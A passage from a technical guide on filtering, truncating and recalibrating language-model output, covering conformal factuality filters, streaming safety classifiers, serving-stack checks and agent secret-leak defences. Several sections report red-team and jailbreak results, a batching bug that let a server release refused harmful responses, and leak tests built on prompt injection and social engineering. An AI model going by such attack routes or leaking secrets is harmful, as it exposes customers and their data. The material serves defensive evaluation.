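The shop does this for *n* answers and sorts their values from lowest to highest. If it can accept a false claim in a share α of its answers, it uses the value at rank

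*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With *n* = 99 and α = 0.1, *k* is 100 × 0.9 = 90. If the 90th value is 0.81, the shop delivers only claims that score above 0.81.

The answer to the next customer's question also has a lowest safe threshold, but nobody knows it because the answer's claims haven't been checked. This threshold and those of the 99 calibration answers make 100 values. If the new question comes from the same source as the others, its threshold is equally likely to be at any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. If it is, 0.81 is at least as high as the threshold, and the filter removes all the answer's false claims. Ties between values can only raise the 90% chance.

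The formula also shows how many calibration answers the shop needs. For a 95% target, 30 answers give a rank of 30, so the shop uses the highest value. With fewer than 19 answers, the required rank is greater than *n*, and the shop can guarantee 95% only by deleting everything.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4, using 50 questions for each of three tasks. Only about 25% of GPT-4's biographies were free of false claims. When the researchers scored each claim by how often it appeared in five other answers, filtering raised that share to about 80% and kept around half of the claims. In a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, the filter removed his date and place of birth and a claim about award nominations, but kept the description of his career.

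### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee is that if the shop repeatedly drew 99 calibration questions and one new question from the same source, at least 90% of the new answers would contain no false claim after filtering. The questions must be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 questions is equally likely, so nothing distinguishes the new one from the rest.

The 90% guarantee is an average over all questions, so it does not give the probability that a particular answer is true. Suppose 80% of questions are about popular products and 20% are about obscure ones. The filter could make 97% of the first group's answers error-free and only 62% of the second's, and still average 90%. The guarantee also does not limit how many false claims the remaining 10% of answers contain. The long-run rate varies with the answers used for calibration. With 99 of them, it typically differs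 from 90% by about three percentage points.

The guarantee no longer holds if the questions or answers change. Chen and colleagues calibrated a filter on claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to answers from a smaller open model. At strict settings, the share of answers without errors could fall below the target, especially in mathematics. The share also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible falsehoods. Putting enough similar falsehoods in the calibration set restored the target rate but left many more answers empty. The shop should therefore recalibrate when it adds a new product range or its supplier changes the model.

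Wrong labels weaken the guarantee in a less visible way. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled their answers by hand because they had found extensive errors in crowd workers' labels from earlier research. Later experiments often use a language model instead, so the guarantee is only as accurate as that model's labels. If 5% of the answers it labels correct contain a false claim, a supposed 90% rate of correct answers is really about 86%.

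The splitter can also lose context. Suppose the guarantee lasts two years only if the buyer registers the grinder within 30 days. A poor splitter might produce one claim that the guarantee lasts two years and another that buyers should register within 30 days. If the filter removes the second claim, the customer sees an unconditional guarantee. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) addresses this problem with a filter that requires the remaining claims to be coherent together as well as factual.

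The model that joins the surviving claims can also add or drop a claim by mistake. The proof assumes that it does neither, and no prompt can ensure that. The shop could avoid this risk by showing the claims as a list.

### Empty answers and lost text

An empty answer contains no false claims, so it counts as a success. The rate that the method controls is

share of answers left empty + (share not empty × share of those with no false claims)

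An application could therefore meet a 90% target by deleting three quarters of its answers at random and delivering the rest unchanged, even if only 60% of its answers were error-free (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.9).

*Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Rehman and Yeh, September 2026) tested a filter on systems that search for documents several times before answering. With GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, raising the filter's target from 80% to 95% reduced the share of answers with any text left from 65% to 10%. Among the answers that still had text, the share with every claim supported rose only from 70% to 72%, so nearly all of the apparent improvement came from deleting whole answers.

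Their October paper tested a newer model, GPT-6 Luna, which decided for itself when to search again. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, reported these results:

| Questions | Target | Answers with any text left | Claims kept | Of those answers, fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | No filter | 100% | 100% | 81% |
| HotpotQA | 90% | 80% | 62% | 89% |
| HotpotQA | 95% | 36% | 24% | 95% |
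| Natural Questions | No filter | 100% | 100% | 65% |
| Natural Questions | 90% | 51% | 36% | 85% |
| Natural Questions | 95% | 17% | 11% | 89% |
| TriviaQA | No filter | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| TriviaQA | 90% | 74% | 70% | 89% |
| TriviaQA | 95% | 51% | 43% | 96% |

Here the filter made the remaining answers more reliable but left most questions unanswered. Few organizations would accept an assistant that answers only 17% of questions, even if 89% of those answers are fully supported.

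These experiments probably exaggerate the loss at the 95% target. Each used only 60 questions per dataset and calibrated on 30 of them, so the formula always selected the highest value, which corresponds to a target of nearly 97%. The scores also came from a similarity measure, which is poor at detecting a wrong date or name. On the other hand, the same model wrote, split and labelled the answers, so the labels may have missed some of its errors.

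A claim can also be kept without being useful. If a customer asks when the manufacturer launched the grinder, telling them that it has steel burrs doesn't answer the question. Chen and colleagues therefore also measure whether the remaining text contains enough correct information to answer the question, which is closer to what a customer needs.

### Replacing a claim with a vaguer one

The application can often keep part of a doubtful claim. If only the month is wrong in "The manufacturer launched it in March 2021", the application could shorten the claim to "The manufacturer launched it in 2021". Adding "probably" instead would leave the wrong month in place.

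Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, have the model write a series of increasingly vague versions of each doubtful claim and score them all. The application keeps the most specific version above the threshold, or deletes the claim if none qualifies. To measure the information lost, they count how many people or things each version could describe:

information = 1 − log(number that fit the claim) ÷ log(number of that type)

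Wikidata, a public database, lists about 12.4 million people, including 20,313 born in London and 135,340 born in England. "Born in London" therefore has an information score of 0.39, and "born in England" has a score of 0.28. Replacing the first claim with the second keeps about 70% of the information, while deleting it keeps none.

Goren and colleagues tested five models and compared error rates at different levels of retained information. Their full method's combined error measure was 21% lower than deletion's on biographies and 13% lower on questions about many subjects. They also tested a simpler method, which asked the model to revise each doubtful claim once. The full method's error measure was only 7–8% lower than the simpler method's on average, so developers should probably try the simpler one first.

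A larger test suggests that the benefit can be small when the original answers are good. In *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 answer 2,280 questions, producing 11,705 claims. Their system could keep a claim, make it vaguer or delete it. They counted a vaguer claim as keeping 60% of its original detail.

| Method | Claims delivered | Share supported | Detail kept |
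|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 11,705 | 92.3% | 100% |
| Deliver or withhold whole answers | 7,365 | 98.3% | 62.9% |
| Delete doubtful claims | 10,823 | 98.8% | 92.5% |
| Keep, make vaguer or delete | 11,085 | 98.7% | 93.8% |

Deletion alone removed about 770 unsupported claims and only 110 supported ones, which is an excellent result. The vaguer versions saved only about 260 more claims, or 2% of the total. However, Huang, Xu and colleagues allowed up to 10% of claims to be unsupported, a limit the unfiltered answers already met, and they say that their calibration is not a full conformal guarantee. Their results therefore do not show that a filter can guarantee nearly error-free answers while removing so few supported claims.

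Vaguer wording is more useful when an answer contains a single fact, because deleting that fact leaves nothing. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, ask the model the same question many times and write a claim that covers several of its answers. If the model usually dates Brexit to 2020 but sometimes to 2019 or 2016, the system starts with 2020 and adds 2019 before 2016 because it is closer to 2020. The claim might then be that Brexit happened in 2019 or 2020. Calibration determines how many of the answers the claim must cover.

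With this approach, a model with 7 billion parameters was more accurate than GPT-4o on a difficult set of questions. But the scoring did not penalise vagueness, and vague claims are easier to get right, so the result does not mean that the smaller model had more knowledge.

### Choosing among whole answers

Deleting claims is especially damaging when each claim depends on the one before. A solution to a mathematics problem is useless without its final step, even if every remaining line is correct. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson et al., June 2026) proposes choosing among complete answers instead of cutting claims out of one.

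Their system generates 20 answers to each question. A second model scores every claim on the assumption that the earlier ones are correct, and the system multiplies these scores together. An answer with ten claims that each score 0.95 gets about 0.60. The system discards answers below a calibrated threshold and picks one of the rest at random, or declines to answer. If *s* is the share of answers that pass, the chance of declining is

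0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9*s*)

The chance of a refusal is 10% if all 20 answers pass, 18% if ten do and 69% if only one does. The system therefore refuses more often on questions that are difficult for the model, and gives complete answers to the others.

Emmenegger and colleagues compared this method with Mohri and Hashimoto's claim deletion, with answers written by Llama-3.3-70B. On mathematics, claim deletion left a very high share of solutions incomplete once the target reached 60%. The new method produced more complete solutions, and when it did answer, completeness rose with the target.

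The new method's biographies were more complete and helpful, but slightly less likely to be free of false claims. The method also refused more often, and GPT-5.4 rated the edited biographies higher when refusals were included. For the grinder question, deleting the date is probably better, since the other facts do not depend on it. Writing 20 answers to each question would also be expensive for the shop.

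### Releasing only what the evidence supports

An evidence-based release gate lets the application deliver a claim only if a retrieved document supports it, rather than using a target rate. An employee can check any single decision by reading the document. But the rule does not show how often the gate will be wrong, so the shop has to measure that separately.

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) describes a gate that scores support and contradiction separately. A claim is supported, contradicted, contested (some documents support it and others contradict it) or unknown. A support score alone would not distinguish supported claims from contested ones. The gate also tries to rebuild the original answer from its claims, to detect any that were left out when the answer was split.

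In a test on HotpotQA, the gate caught every contradiction Koomullil planted and wrongly blocked 6.4% of the acceptable cases. A similarity check could catch them all only by wrongly blocking at least 26.6%. This is a good result, but planted contradictions may be easier to detect than a model's own mistakes, and Koomullil had revised the test's hypotheses after earlier versions.

The gate can also account for dependencies between claims. In an invented medical example, an answer gives a diagnosis, a drug, a dose frequency, an allergy check and a follow-up schedule. The evidence contradicts the allergy check, so the system removes it, along with the drug recommendation that relies on it. It also removes the follow-up schedule, which has too little support. It still delivers the dose frequency, which is meaningless without the drug. To prevent this, the developers would have to specify that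 dependency too.

Other gates make one decision about the whole answer. *SURE-RAG* (2026) classifies the evidence for an answer as supporting it, refuting it or insufficient, and then delivers the answer or declines. *Cordon-MAS* (2026) checks claims before the final answer is written. One model approves claims from the documents, another decides whether there are enough of them, and a third writes the answer without seeing the documents. A planted falsehood can reach the third model only if the first approves it.

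*Cordon-MAS* also treats evidence from a single document as insufficient. This is sensible for web pages, which anyone can write, but it would stop the shop's assistant from giving a delivery date that appears only in the order database. The shop should accept a single source if it controls that source, and otherwise require more than one.

Conformal calibration can also use a gate's support scores. The shop would then have a document supporting each claim and an estimate of how often its answers contain an error. Neither would protect Priya Nair's privacy, because a staff record could support the statement about her surgery.

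## Cutting a response short

Deleting the doubtful launch date from the grinder reply leaves the rest of the text in place, whereas truncation removes everything after the cut, including true statements. But truncation can stop a leak while the model is still writing, and it saves the computation needed for the rest of the reply.

### Where the cut falls

A length cap stops a response once it reaches a fixed number of tokens, regardless of content. Caps limit costs and stop a model stuck in a repetitive loop. They also limit how much one reply can leak, so a 300-token cap prevents a reply from reproducing a whole chapter of Harry Potter. But a phone number takes up only a few tokens, so no practical cap would have protected the stranger in the parcel case.

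An alarm stop ends generation when a check finds a problem. The reader keeps any text the application has already displayed, which may include the problem. Prefix delivery also ends generation, but the application delivers only the text before the flagged passage.

In the printer reply, the assistant gave a contractor the shop's courier key. A 300-token cap would not change that reply. An alarm stop might come after most of the key was already on the screen. Prefix delivery would give the contractor only the words "The label printer stopped because our courier key". That would protect the key and the night manager's medical history, but it would remove the explanation the contractor needed, which redaction would have kept.

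### How much text to hold back

To deliver only a safe prefix of a streamed reply, the application must hold back the newest text until it passes a check. Suppose the application instead displays each token immediately. The model writes 50 tokens a second, the application starts a check after every 50 tokens, and each check takes 0.2 seconds. In the worst case, a bad passage begins just after a check has started. The reader then sees 50 bad tokens before the next check starts and another 10 while it runs, for a total of 60.

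With a speed of *r* tokens a second, a check every *c* tokens and *d* seconds per check, the general formulas are:

exposed tokens = *c* + *rd*

delay that prevents the exposure = *c*/*r* + *d*

Holding back the newest 60 tokens therefore removes the exposure and makes each word appear 1.2 seconds late, but the text appears at its normal speed once it starts. Checking every 10 tokens would reduce the exposure to 20 tokens and the delay to 0.4 seconds, but would take five times as many checks.

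These figures assume that the check can detect a bad passage from its first token. If it needs all 12 tokens of a key, the first 11 may already be on the screen when the worst case begins, so the application should hold back 71 tokens.

The pieces of text that the application checks also have to overlap. Suppose a 12-token key runs from token 45 to token 56. If the application checks tokens 1 to 50 and then tokens 51 to 100, each check covers only half the key, and neither half matches the pattern. Each piece should therefore start with the last 11 tokens of the previous one. In general, the overlap should be one token shorter than the longest string the check must find.

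Overlapping windows are enough to match a pattern, but a check of meaning may need the whole reply so far, because one sentence can make another sensitive, as in the reply about Priya Nair. Checking a 1,000-token reply every 50 tokens means processing 10,500 tokens in total if each check rereads from the beginning, compared with about 1,200 if the windows overlap by 11 tokens.

### False alarms in streaming classifiers

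A classifier that checks a response as it is generated has many chances to stop it by mistake. *NExT-Guard* (2026), which compares such classifiers, counts a response as unsafe if the classifier triggers at any point. If each harmless token had a 1 in 10,000 chance of triggering the classifier, independently of the others, the classifier would stop about 9.5% of harmless 1,000-token responses.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a classifier from the developers of the open Qwen models, Qwen3Guard-Stream, that reduces this problem. It labels every token safe, controversial or unsafe, and flags a response only when two tokens in a row are controversial or unsafe. In the example above, this rule would reduce false stops to about 1 in 100,000 replies if the classifier's errors on neighbouring tokens were independent. The real improvement is probably much smaller, because neighbouring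 tokens share nearly the same context and a classifier that misjudges one will often misjudge the next.

Training a streaming classifier is also harder, because most training data has one label for a whole response and doesn't show where the harm begins. To find that point, the Qwen developers had several models continue each response from every token. They marked the first token at which at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial and a separate model classified the text so far as harmful. Without the second check, they might have marked a harmless opening because models tend to continue it with harmful text.

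Judging a response before it is complete makes the classifier somewhat less accurate. On English responses, the largest streaming version had an average F1 score of 0.811, compared with 0.839 for the version that reads complete responses. The loss is modest for a service that has to stream, but these tests cover harmful content and don't measure how well the classifier would protect a customer's phone number.

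Anthropic has published figures from real traffic for classifiers meant to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an early version increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations, or about 19 conversations, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage system that needs much less compute. The first stage is a linear probe, a very small classifier that reads the activations the model computes anyway as it writes. The system averages the probe's scores over neighbouring tokens, so one odd token rarely causes an alarm. If the average passes a threshold, a larger classifier reads the user's message and the response together, and the system combines the two scores.

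In December 2025, Anthropic ran this system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a shadow deployment, recording what the system would have done. The probe sent 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic. Some of those flags were presumably correct, so the share of harmless requests it would have refused was probably lower.

The new system built by Cunningham and colleagues refused 0.05% of live traffic, about a third less than the 0.073% refused by their rebuilt version of the older design. They also compare 0.05% with the earlier figure of 0.38%, which suggests a sevenfold improvement, but the rebuilt version is the fairer comparison. The reduction in computing was larger, since the new system needed 3.5% of the computing that the rebuilt one did. It also resisted attack better. Paid testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts,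 compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design.

A shop cannot expect its own filter to have a refusal rate of 0.05%. Very few people ask about nerve agents, but phone numbers and addresses appear in a large share of the shop's replies, so its filter must handle many more borderline cases.

### Checks inside the serving software

For a probe to work, the software that runs the model has to collect the activations, match them to the right request and hold the text until the check has finished. *Language Model Security Modules* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework that does this for any detector that reads a model's activations.

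Matching the detector's results to the right requests is difficult because a server processes many requests in one batch and moves them around as others finish. To measure the danger, the researchers changed their software to store results by position in the batch without clearing them for new requests. With the same detector and rules, the server then released 878 responses to harmful requests that it had previously refused. At the shop, the same fault could cut off one customer's reply because of something in another's. The framework also records whether each required check ran, and it sends a fixed refusal if one failed.

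The researchers tested two schedules on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. One checks the response once, after 64 tokens, and the other checks after every token.

| Measure | No check | One check at token 64 | Check at every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that succeeded (HarmBench) | 39.4% | 3.3% | 5.5% |
| Harmless requests refused (XSTest) | 0.8% | 3.1% | 5.2% |

More frequent checking did worse on both measures, probably because it usually acted on less text. Half of its interventions came within the first 14 tokens. But the single check ignores everything after token 64. It also never runs on shorter answers, so the developer must decide whether to deliver those unchecked or refuse them. The shop's reply about the parcel would probably be too short to be checked.

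XSTest consists of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, so its refusal rates are higher than a normal service would see. On a more ordinary set of 3,042 requests, the single check intervened 2.2% of the time. This is still 44 times the rate Anthropic recorded, though the two systems protect different models and look for different kinds of harm. Almost all the interventions were on open-ended requests, and none were on mathematics or programming tasks from the test sets.

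With the serving software's usual optimisations switched on, the framework kept at least 96% of normal throughput (tokens produced per second) with every detector. A simpler way of attaching the same detector kept only 35–49%.

The throughput figure excludes a delay that users would notice. In these tests, the software held each response until the model had finished, so that a refusal could discard all of it. At 50 tokens a second, a user would wait six seconds for the first word of a 300-token reply. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues say the framework could also release tokens as soon as the relevant checks have passed, but a later refusal could not withdraw them.

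### Stopping secrets between agents

Holding text back is less of a problem when the next reader is another model, because nobody is watching the words appear. Doing so can also prevent more harm. In the earlier example, three agents each had a 5% chance of repeating a secret, so the chance that at least one would leak it was 14%. If a check at each agent stopped four out of five repetitions, each agent's chance would fall to 1% and the combined chance to about 3%. A check on only the final reply would leave the secret in the agents' shared record and possibly in the logs.

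PRISM, the system developed by Tapwal and colleagues, checks every token before it enters the shared record. It relies partly on a change in the model's behaviour when it copies a key. In open-ended writing, many next tokens are plausible, but in the middle of a copied key the model is nearly certain what comes next. The same is true when it copies a harmless order number, so PRISM also looks for text that resembles a credential. It combines 16 signals of both kinds into a risk score between 0 and 1:

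*risk* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*w*₁*f*₁ + … + *w*₁₆*f*₁₆ + *b*))

Each *f* is a signal, measured in standard deviations from its average in the training data. Each *w* is a learned weight, and *b* is −2.195. When every signal is at its average, the score is 0.10. The largest weights are 0.883 for text that looks like an identifier, 0.778 for probability concentrated on a few tokens and 0.554 for low uncertainty. With the other signals at their averages, the score is about 0.5 if these three are each one standard deviation above average, and about 0.76 if they are each one and a half above.

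Below 0.30, PRISM passes the token. From 0.30 up to 0.60, it replaces the token with a mask, which is a form of redaction. At 0.60 or above, it writes a redaction marker and stops the agent's output.

Uncertainty alone would be a poor guide. On a scale from 0 to 1, it averaged 0.094 in outputs that leaked and 0.183 in clean ones, with a standard deviation of 0.14 in both groups, so the groups overlap heavily. The text signals are useful on their own. A version that used only these leaked in 1.4% of tasks in a smaller test. Companies whose supplier does not provide token probabilities could use this version.

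After generation, PRISM runs a second check for fragments of known secrets. It splits each secret into overlapping runs of eight characters, stores a fingerprint of each run and searches the output for matches. The courier key has 20 characters and so 13 runs, which means the check could detect the key even if the model wrote only part of it. In the experiment, the check found nothing that the risk score had missed.

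Fingerprints of short runs are also less secure than fingerprints of whole keys. Eight letters and digits have about 218 trillion combinations, and a machine that tests ten billion a second can try them all in about six hours. Someone who stole the list could recover the runs and join them into the key. Developers can prevent this by using fingerprints that depend on a secret they store elsewhere.

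Tapwal and colleagues tested PRISM on 2,000 tasks, each of which went through four agents built on small open models. These are the main results:

| Defence | Tasks that leaked a secret | Reported recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | – |
| Presidio | 65.8% | 0.054 |
| Language model judge | 63.1% | 0.081 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 49.3% | 0.280 |
| detect-secrets, a credential scanner | 43.3% | 0.279 |
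| Classifier trained on text features | 19.2% | 0.520 |
| Model trained to mark secret spans | 15.0% | 0.562 |
| PRISM | 0.0% | 0.712 |

A recall of 0.712 is compatible with no leaks because of how recall is measured here. For PRISM and seven of the eight other defences, the reported recall equals the leak rate without a defence minus the leak rate with it, so it is the share of all 2,000 tasks in which the defence prevented a leak. Only 71.2% of tasks leaked without a defence (first row), so 0.712 is the highest possible score. Under the usual definition, the same recall would mean that the check missed about 29% of bad items.

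PRISM's recall is 100% and the span-marking model's is 79% by the usual definition, which includes only the 1,424 tasks that leaked without a defence. Tapwal and colleagues explain the gap differently. They say, for instance, that recall is measured over suspicious spans and the leak rate over tasks, but that would not explain why the other defences follow the same pattern.

The paper's figures for utility and false alarms are harder to believe. It reports no false alarms and a utility of 89.3%, defined as the share of tasks whose output PRISM left unchanged. But PRISM could not have stopped leaks in 71.2% of tasks while changing only 10.7% of outputs. The paper's risk scores put 67.9% of tasks at or above the threshold for a halt. Those tasks include about 31% of the ones that had not leaked, so PRISM may have cut off a good deal of harmless work.

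PRISM may also have stopped some jobs before there was anything to leak. In a smaller analysis, 18 of its 25 first halts came at the planning agent, which had not retrieved any secrets. The researchers regard this as a useful early warning. However, a job halted at the planning stage does not get finished, and a count of unchanged outputs does not measure how many jobs the agents finished.

Even the mildest tasks in the experiment, the 700 "low-pressure" ones, don't count as clean inputs, although the researchers describe them as benign queries with minimal adversarial intent. They came from the same 13 attack categories as the rest, including prompt injection and social engineering, and each targeted one to three secrets. Without a defence, secrets leaked in 70.4% of low-pressure cases and 73.5% of high-pressure cases. The similar rates suggest that pressure was not the main cause of the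 leaks.

### Stopping before a likely error

Applications can use the same approach for false statements. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that reads a model's attention maps, which record how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. It scores the response in groups of eight tokens. If its confidence falls below a threshold, the application stops generation and delivers only the text before that point.

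Many monitors of this kind work only on the model they were trained on, because attention heads with similar functions are in different places in different models. LEMON does not depend on the order of the heads, so developers can use it on a new model without collecting new examples.

The threshold determines how much text readers lose. Suppose three replies would each have had 100 tokens, and the monitor lets the first finish, cuts the second after 60 tokens and cuts the third after 20. Coverage, the share of replies delivered in full, is one third. Token coverage, the average share of each reply delivered, is 60%. If 9 of the 180 delivered tokens belong to false statements, the selective risk is about 5%, using a simple count. (The paper's formula gives each reply's tokens a weight that depends on its full length, which makes no difference here.)

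A stricter threshold should lower the risk but deliver less text. Plotting the risk against token coverage for every threshold gives a risk–coverage curve. A smaller area under the curve means fewer errors for the same amount of text.

Bar-Shalom and colleagues tested six models on three tasks that required answers to stick to supplied material. The area averaged 8.9 for the better version of LEMON and 12.3 for a simple method based on the model's token probabilities. In their detailed example, Llama-2-13B answered questions from retrieved passages. Delivering 90% of the text reduced the hallucination rate by more than 43%, and 73% of replies arrived complete.

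That example is one of LEMON's best. With the newer Qwen2.5-7B, the average area fell only from 14.7 to 12.9. Across all the tests, LEMON ranked a false passage as more doubtful than a correct one about 69% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. It adds only 6–8% to generation time on the largest model, but the developer needs access to the model's attention maps. LEMON is a useful warning signal for companies that run their own models, but it is too inaccurate to be the only check.

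Even a perfect monitor would lose a lot of correct text by truncating. Suppose a reply contains ten unrelated claims, each with a 10% chance of being false. On average, stopping just before the first false claim delivers 5.9 true claims, while deleting only the false ones delivers nine. Truncation makes more sense for a calculation, where the steps after a mistake are usually worthless.

### When a cut changes the meaning

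Like a claim filter, truncation can remove the condition that makes a statement true. If the application cuts off "You can return the grinder within 60 days if you haven't opened the box" after "days", the customer reads an unconditional promise. Selective risk and similar measures may not detect this, because every delivered word was correct in the original sentence.

Truncated code and data can do more damage. JSON, a common format for passing data between programs, uses matching brackets, so a program that receives half a JSON record normally rejects it. That is a fairly good outcome, because the application can detect the error. A truncated database command, however, may still run. The command `DELETE FROM orders WHERE status = 'test'` removes test orders, but if the cut comes after `orders`, the remaining words are a valid command that deletes every order. Similarly, a script might switch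 off a fraud check, import records and switch the check back on, so losing its last line would leave the check off.

A length cap can cause all of these problems without raising an error. Most model services report whether a response ended naturally or reached its limit, and the application should never run or store code or data from a response that reached the limit. Asking the model for a short answer and setting the cap well above that length makes truncation less common.

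There are several ways to limit the damage:

| Remedy | What it helps with | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cut back to the last complete sentence | Broken sentences | The next sentence may have contained an exception |
| Tell the reader that the reply is incomplete | The impression that nothing is missing | The reader still lacks the information, and an attacker learns that a check fired |
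| Ask the model to state exceptions first | Lost caveats | The model may not follow the instruction |
| Continue again from the last safe point | Incomplete replies | The model may repeat the problem in slightly different words |
| Validate code and data before use | Output that breaks the format's rules | A shortened command can still be valid |
| Hold the whole reply until the checks finish | Exposure and broken text, since the application can redact or regenerate instead | The reader waits longer |

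For code and data, the application should hold the complete output, because a program gains little from receiving half a command early. For a long report, streaming with a hold-back and a clear notice after any cut is a reasonable compromise. The shop's chat replies are short enough to hold in full. At 50 tokens a second, a 40-token answer about a parcel takes 0.8 seconds to write and 0.2 seconds to check, so the customer would wait about a second.

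## Lowering the confidence an answer expresses or reveals

Unlike truncation, confidence dampening delivers the whole answer and changes only how certain it appears. Softer wording keeps readers from relying too much on the answer, and less precise confidence scores give attackers less information.

One change rarely both makes confidence scores more accurate for customers and keeps useful information from attackers. Rounding 0.9731 to 0.97 does not help a customer if such answers are right only 70% of the time. If a system lowers every score by a fixed formula, an attacker can work out the formula and reverse it.

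### Estimating how likely an answer is to be right

The application needs an estimate of confidence before it can choose wording to match. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compares 27 methods for estimating confidence in medical consultations. It sorts them into three families, according to whether they use the model's token probabilities, the agreement among several answers, or the model's own statement of how sure it is.

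Token probabilities are the cheapest, because the model calculates them anyway. For an answer of *n* tokens, a common formula is

confidence = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

The root keeps long answers from scoring lower just because they have more tokens. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give about 0.71. But this score measures how predictable the wording was, which is only loosely related to whether the answer is true. A model may put nearly all its probability on one day but split it between "Thursday" and "this Thursday", which lowers the score. *CLSGen* (2026) adds that these scores depend on how the model divides text into tokens. A variant called P(True) partly avoids this by showing the model its own answer, asking whether it is true, and reading the probability of the token for "true".

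To measure agreement, the application asks the same question several times and counts how many answers match, ideally after grouping answers with the same meaning. This costs several times as much as asking once. The method also fails when a model repeats its mistake, as the small models tested by Huang and colleagues often did.

Asking the model for a percentage is simple, but the replies are coarse. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, had Qwen3-32B label film reviews as positive or negative and state its confidence each time. It used only eight different values for the whole dataset, and more than half were exactly 95%. They then compared several methods on four classification datasets:

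| Source of the score | Ranks a right answer above a wrong one | Calibration error | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 48% | 0.22 | 1.0 |
| Token probability | 62% | 0.28 | 1.0 |
| Agreement among four answers | 57% | 0.30 | 4.0 |
| Stated confidence | 66% | 0.24 | 1.7 |
| Stated confidence in the two best guesses | 69% | 0.20 | 2.3 |
| Average stated confidence over four answers | 68% | 0.24 | 6.8 |
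| Stated confidence, weighted by digit probabilities | 67% | 0.23 | 1.7 |

Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so 0.24 means they differ by about 24 percentage points. Random numbers did better on this measure than all but one of the real methods, although they contain no information about which answers are right. A developer should therefore not choose a method by calibration error alone. Poor calibration is also easier to correct afterwards than poor ranking, which no adjustment to the scores themselves can fix.

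The last method in the table uses the probabilities the model assigned to the digits. If a model writes "95%" but "85%" was almost as likely, the method gives a value in between. This produced at least 630 different scores on each dataset instead of 12 or fewer.

The estimate can also come from a separate verifier, such as a probe trained on the first model's internal activations or an entailment model that compares the answer with a document. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a probe was generally the most effective method for two of three models, while stated confidence worked best for the third, gpt-oss-20b.

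The results of comparisons like these can depend on how researchers measure confidence. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows this for the choice between stated confidence and token probability, even when the answers are the same. In the work by Merdjanovska and colleagues, agreement among answers fell from first place to last out of five when they stopped drawing straight lines between the points on a graph. Four answers can produce only a few levels of agreement, and the straight lines had raised the method's score by including thresholds that did not exist. The shop should test two or three methods on its own answers before it pays for an expensive one.

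### Correcting the estimate

Temperature scaling is the standard way to lower scores that are too high. It replaces a probability *p* with

*p*′ = sigmoid(logit(*p*) ÷ *T*)

The logit of *p* is the natural logarithm of its odds, *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), and the sigmoid function turns the result back into a probability. The developer fits *T* on answers that people have already checked. (A model's sampling temperature, which controls how varied its replies are, is a different setting.)

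With *T* = 2, the formula takes the square root of the odds. A probability of 0.90 has odds of 9 to 1, which become 3 to 1, a probability of 0.75. Whether the new probability is more accurate depends on how often the answers are right. The Brier score measures this accuracy as the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lower score is better.

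| Answers that are right | Brier score at 0.90 | Brier score at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.25 | 0.2125 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.1125 |

In the first row, the calculation at 0.90 is 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25. Dampening helps because the model was overconfident. In the second row, the model was already calibrated, so dampening makes its scores worse. The two labels do equally well when 82.5% of the answers are right, halfway between 0.75 and 0.90.

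Lowering every confidence score helps only where the model is overconfident, which may be true of some subjects and not others. Suppose a shop's AI assistant gives every answer a confidence of 0.90. It is right 90% of the time about popular products, which account for 80% of questions, and 70% of the time about obscure ones. Its average Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.122. Lowering every confidence score to 0.75 raises the Brier score to 0.1325, while lowering only those for obscure products to 0.75 reduces it to 0.1145. A disclaimer under every reply, such as a warning that the assistant can make mistakes, has the same weakness because customers can't use it to work out which answers to doubt.

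Temperature scaling has two other limits. It pulls every score towards 0.5, so with *T* = 2 a doubtful claim at 0.10 rises to 0.25 and looks more likely than before. And it always leaves 0.5 unchanged, even if answers with that score are right only 30% of the time. Platt scaling fixes the second problem by adding a constant:

*p*′ = sigmoid(*w* × logit(*p*) + *b*)

Temperature scaling is the special case in which *w* = 1/*T* and *b* = 0. If *w* is positive, neither method changes the order of the scores, so a wrong answer that scored higher than a right one still scores higher.

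### Turning a number into a phrase

The customer needs words that convey the corrected number. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) uses a scale based on research into how people understand such words. It assigns "possible" to probabilities above 40% and up to 55%, "likely" up to 70%, "quite likely" up to 80%, "very likely" up to 90% and "certain" to anything higher. The threshold for "certain" is too low for most services, because a statement with a 91% chance of being true is wrong about one time in eleven. The shop could keep "certain" for facts that its own database confirms.

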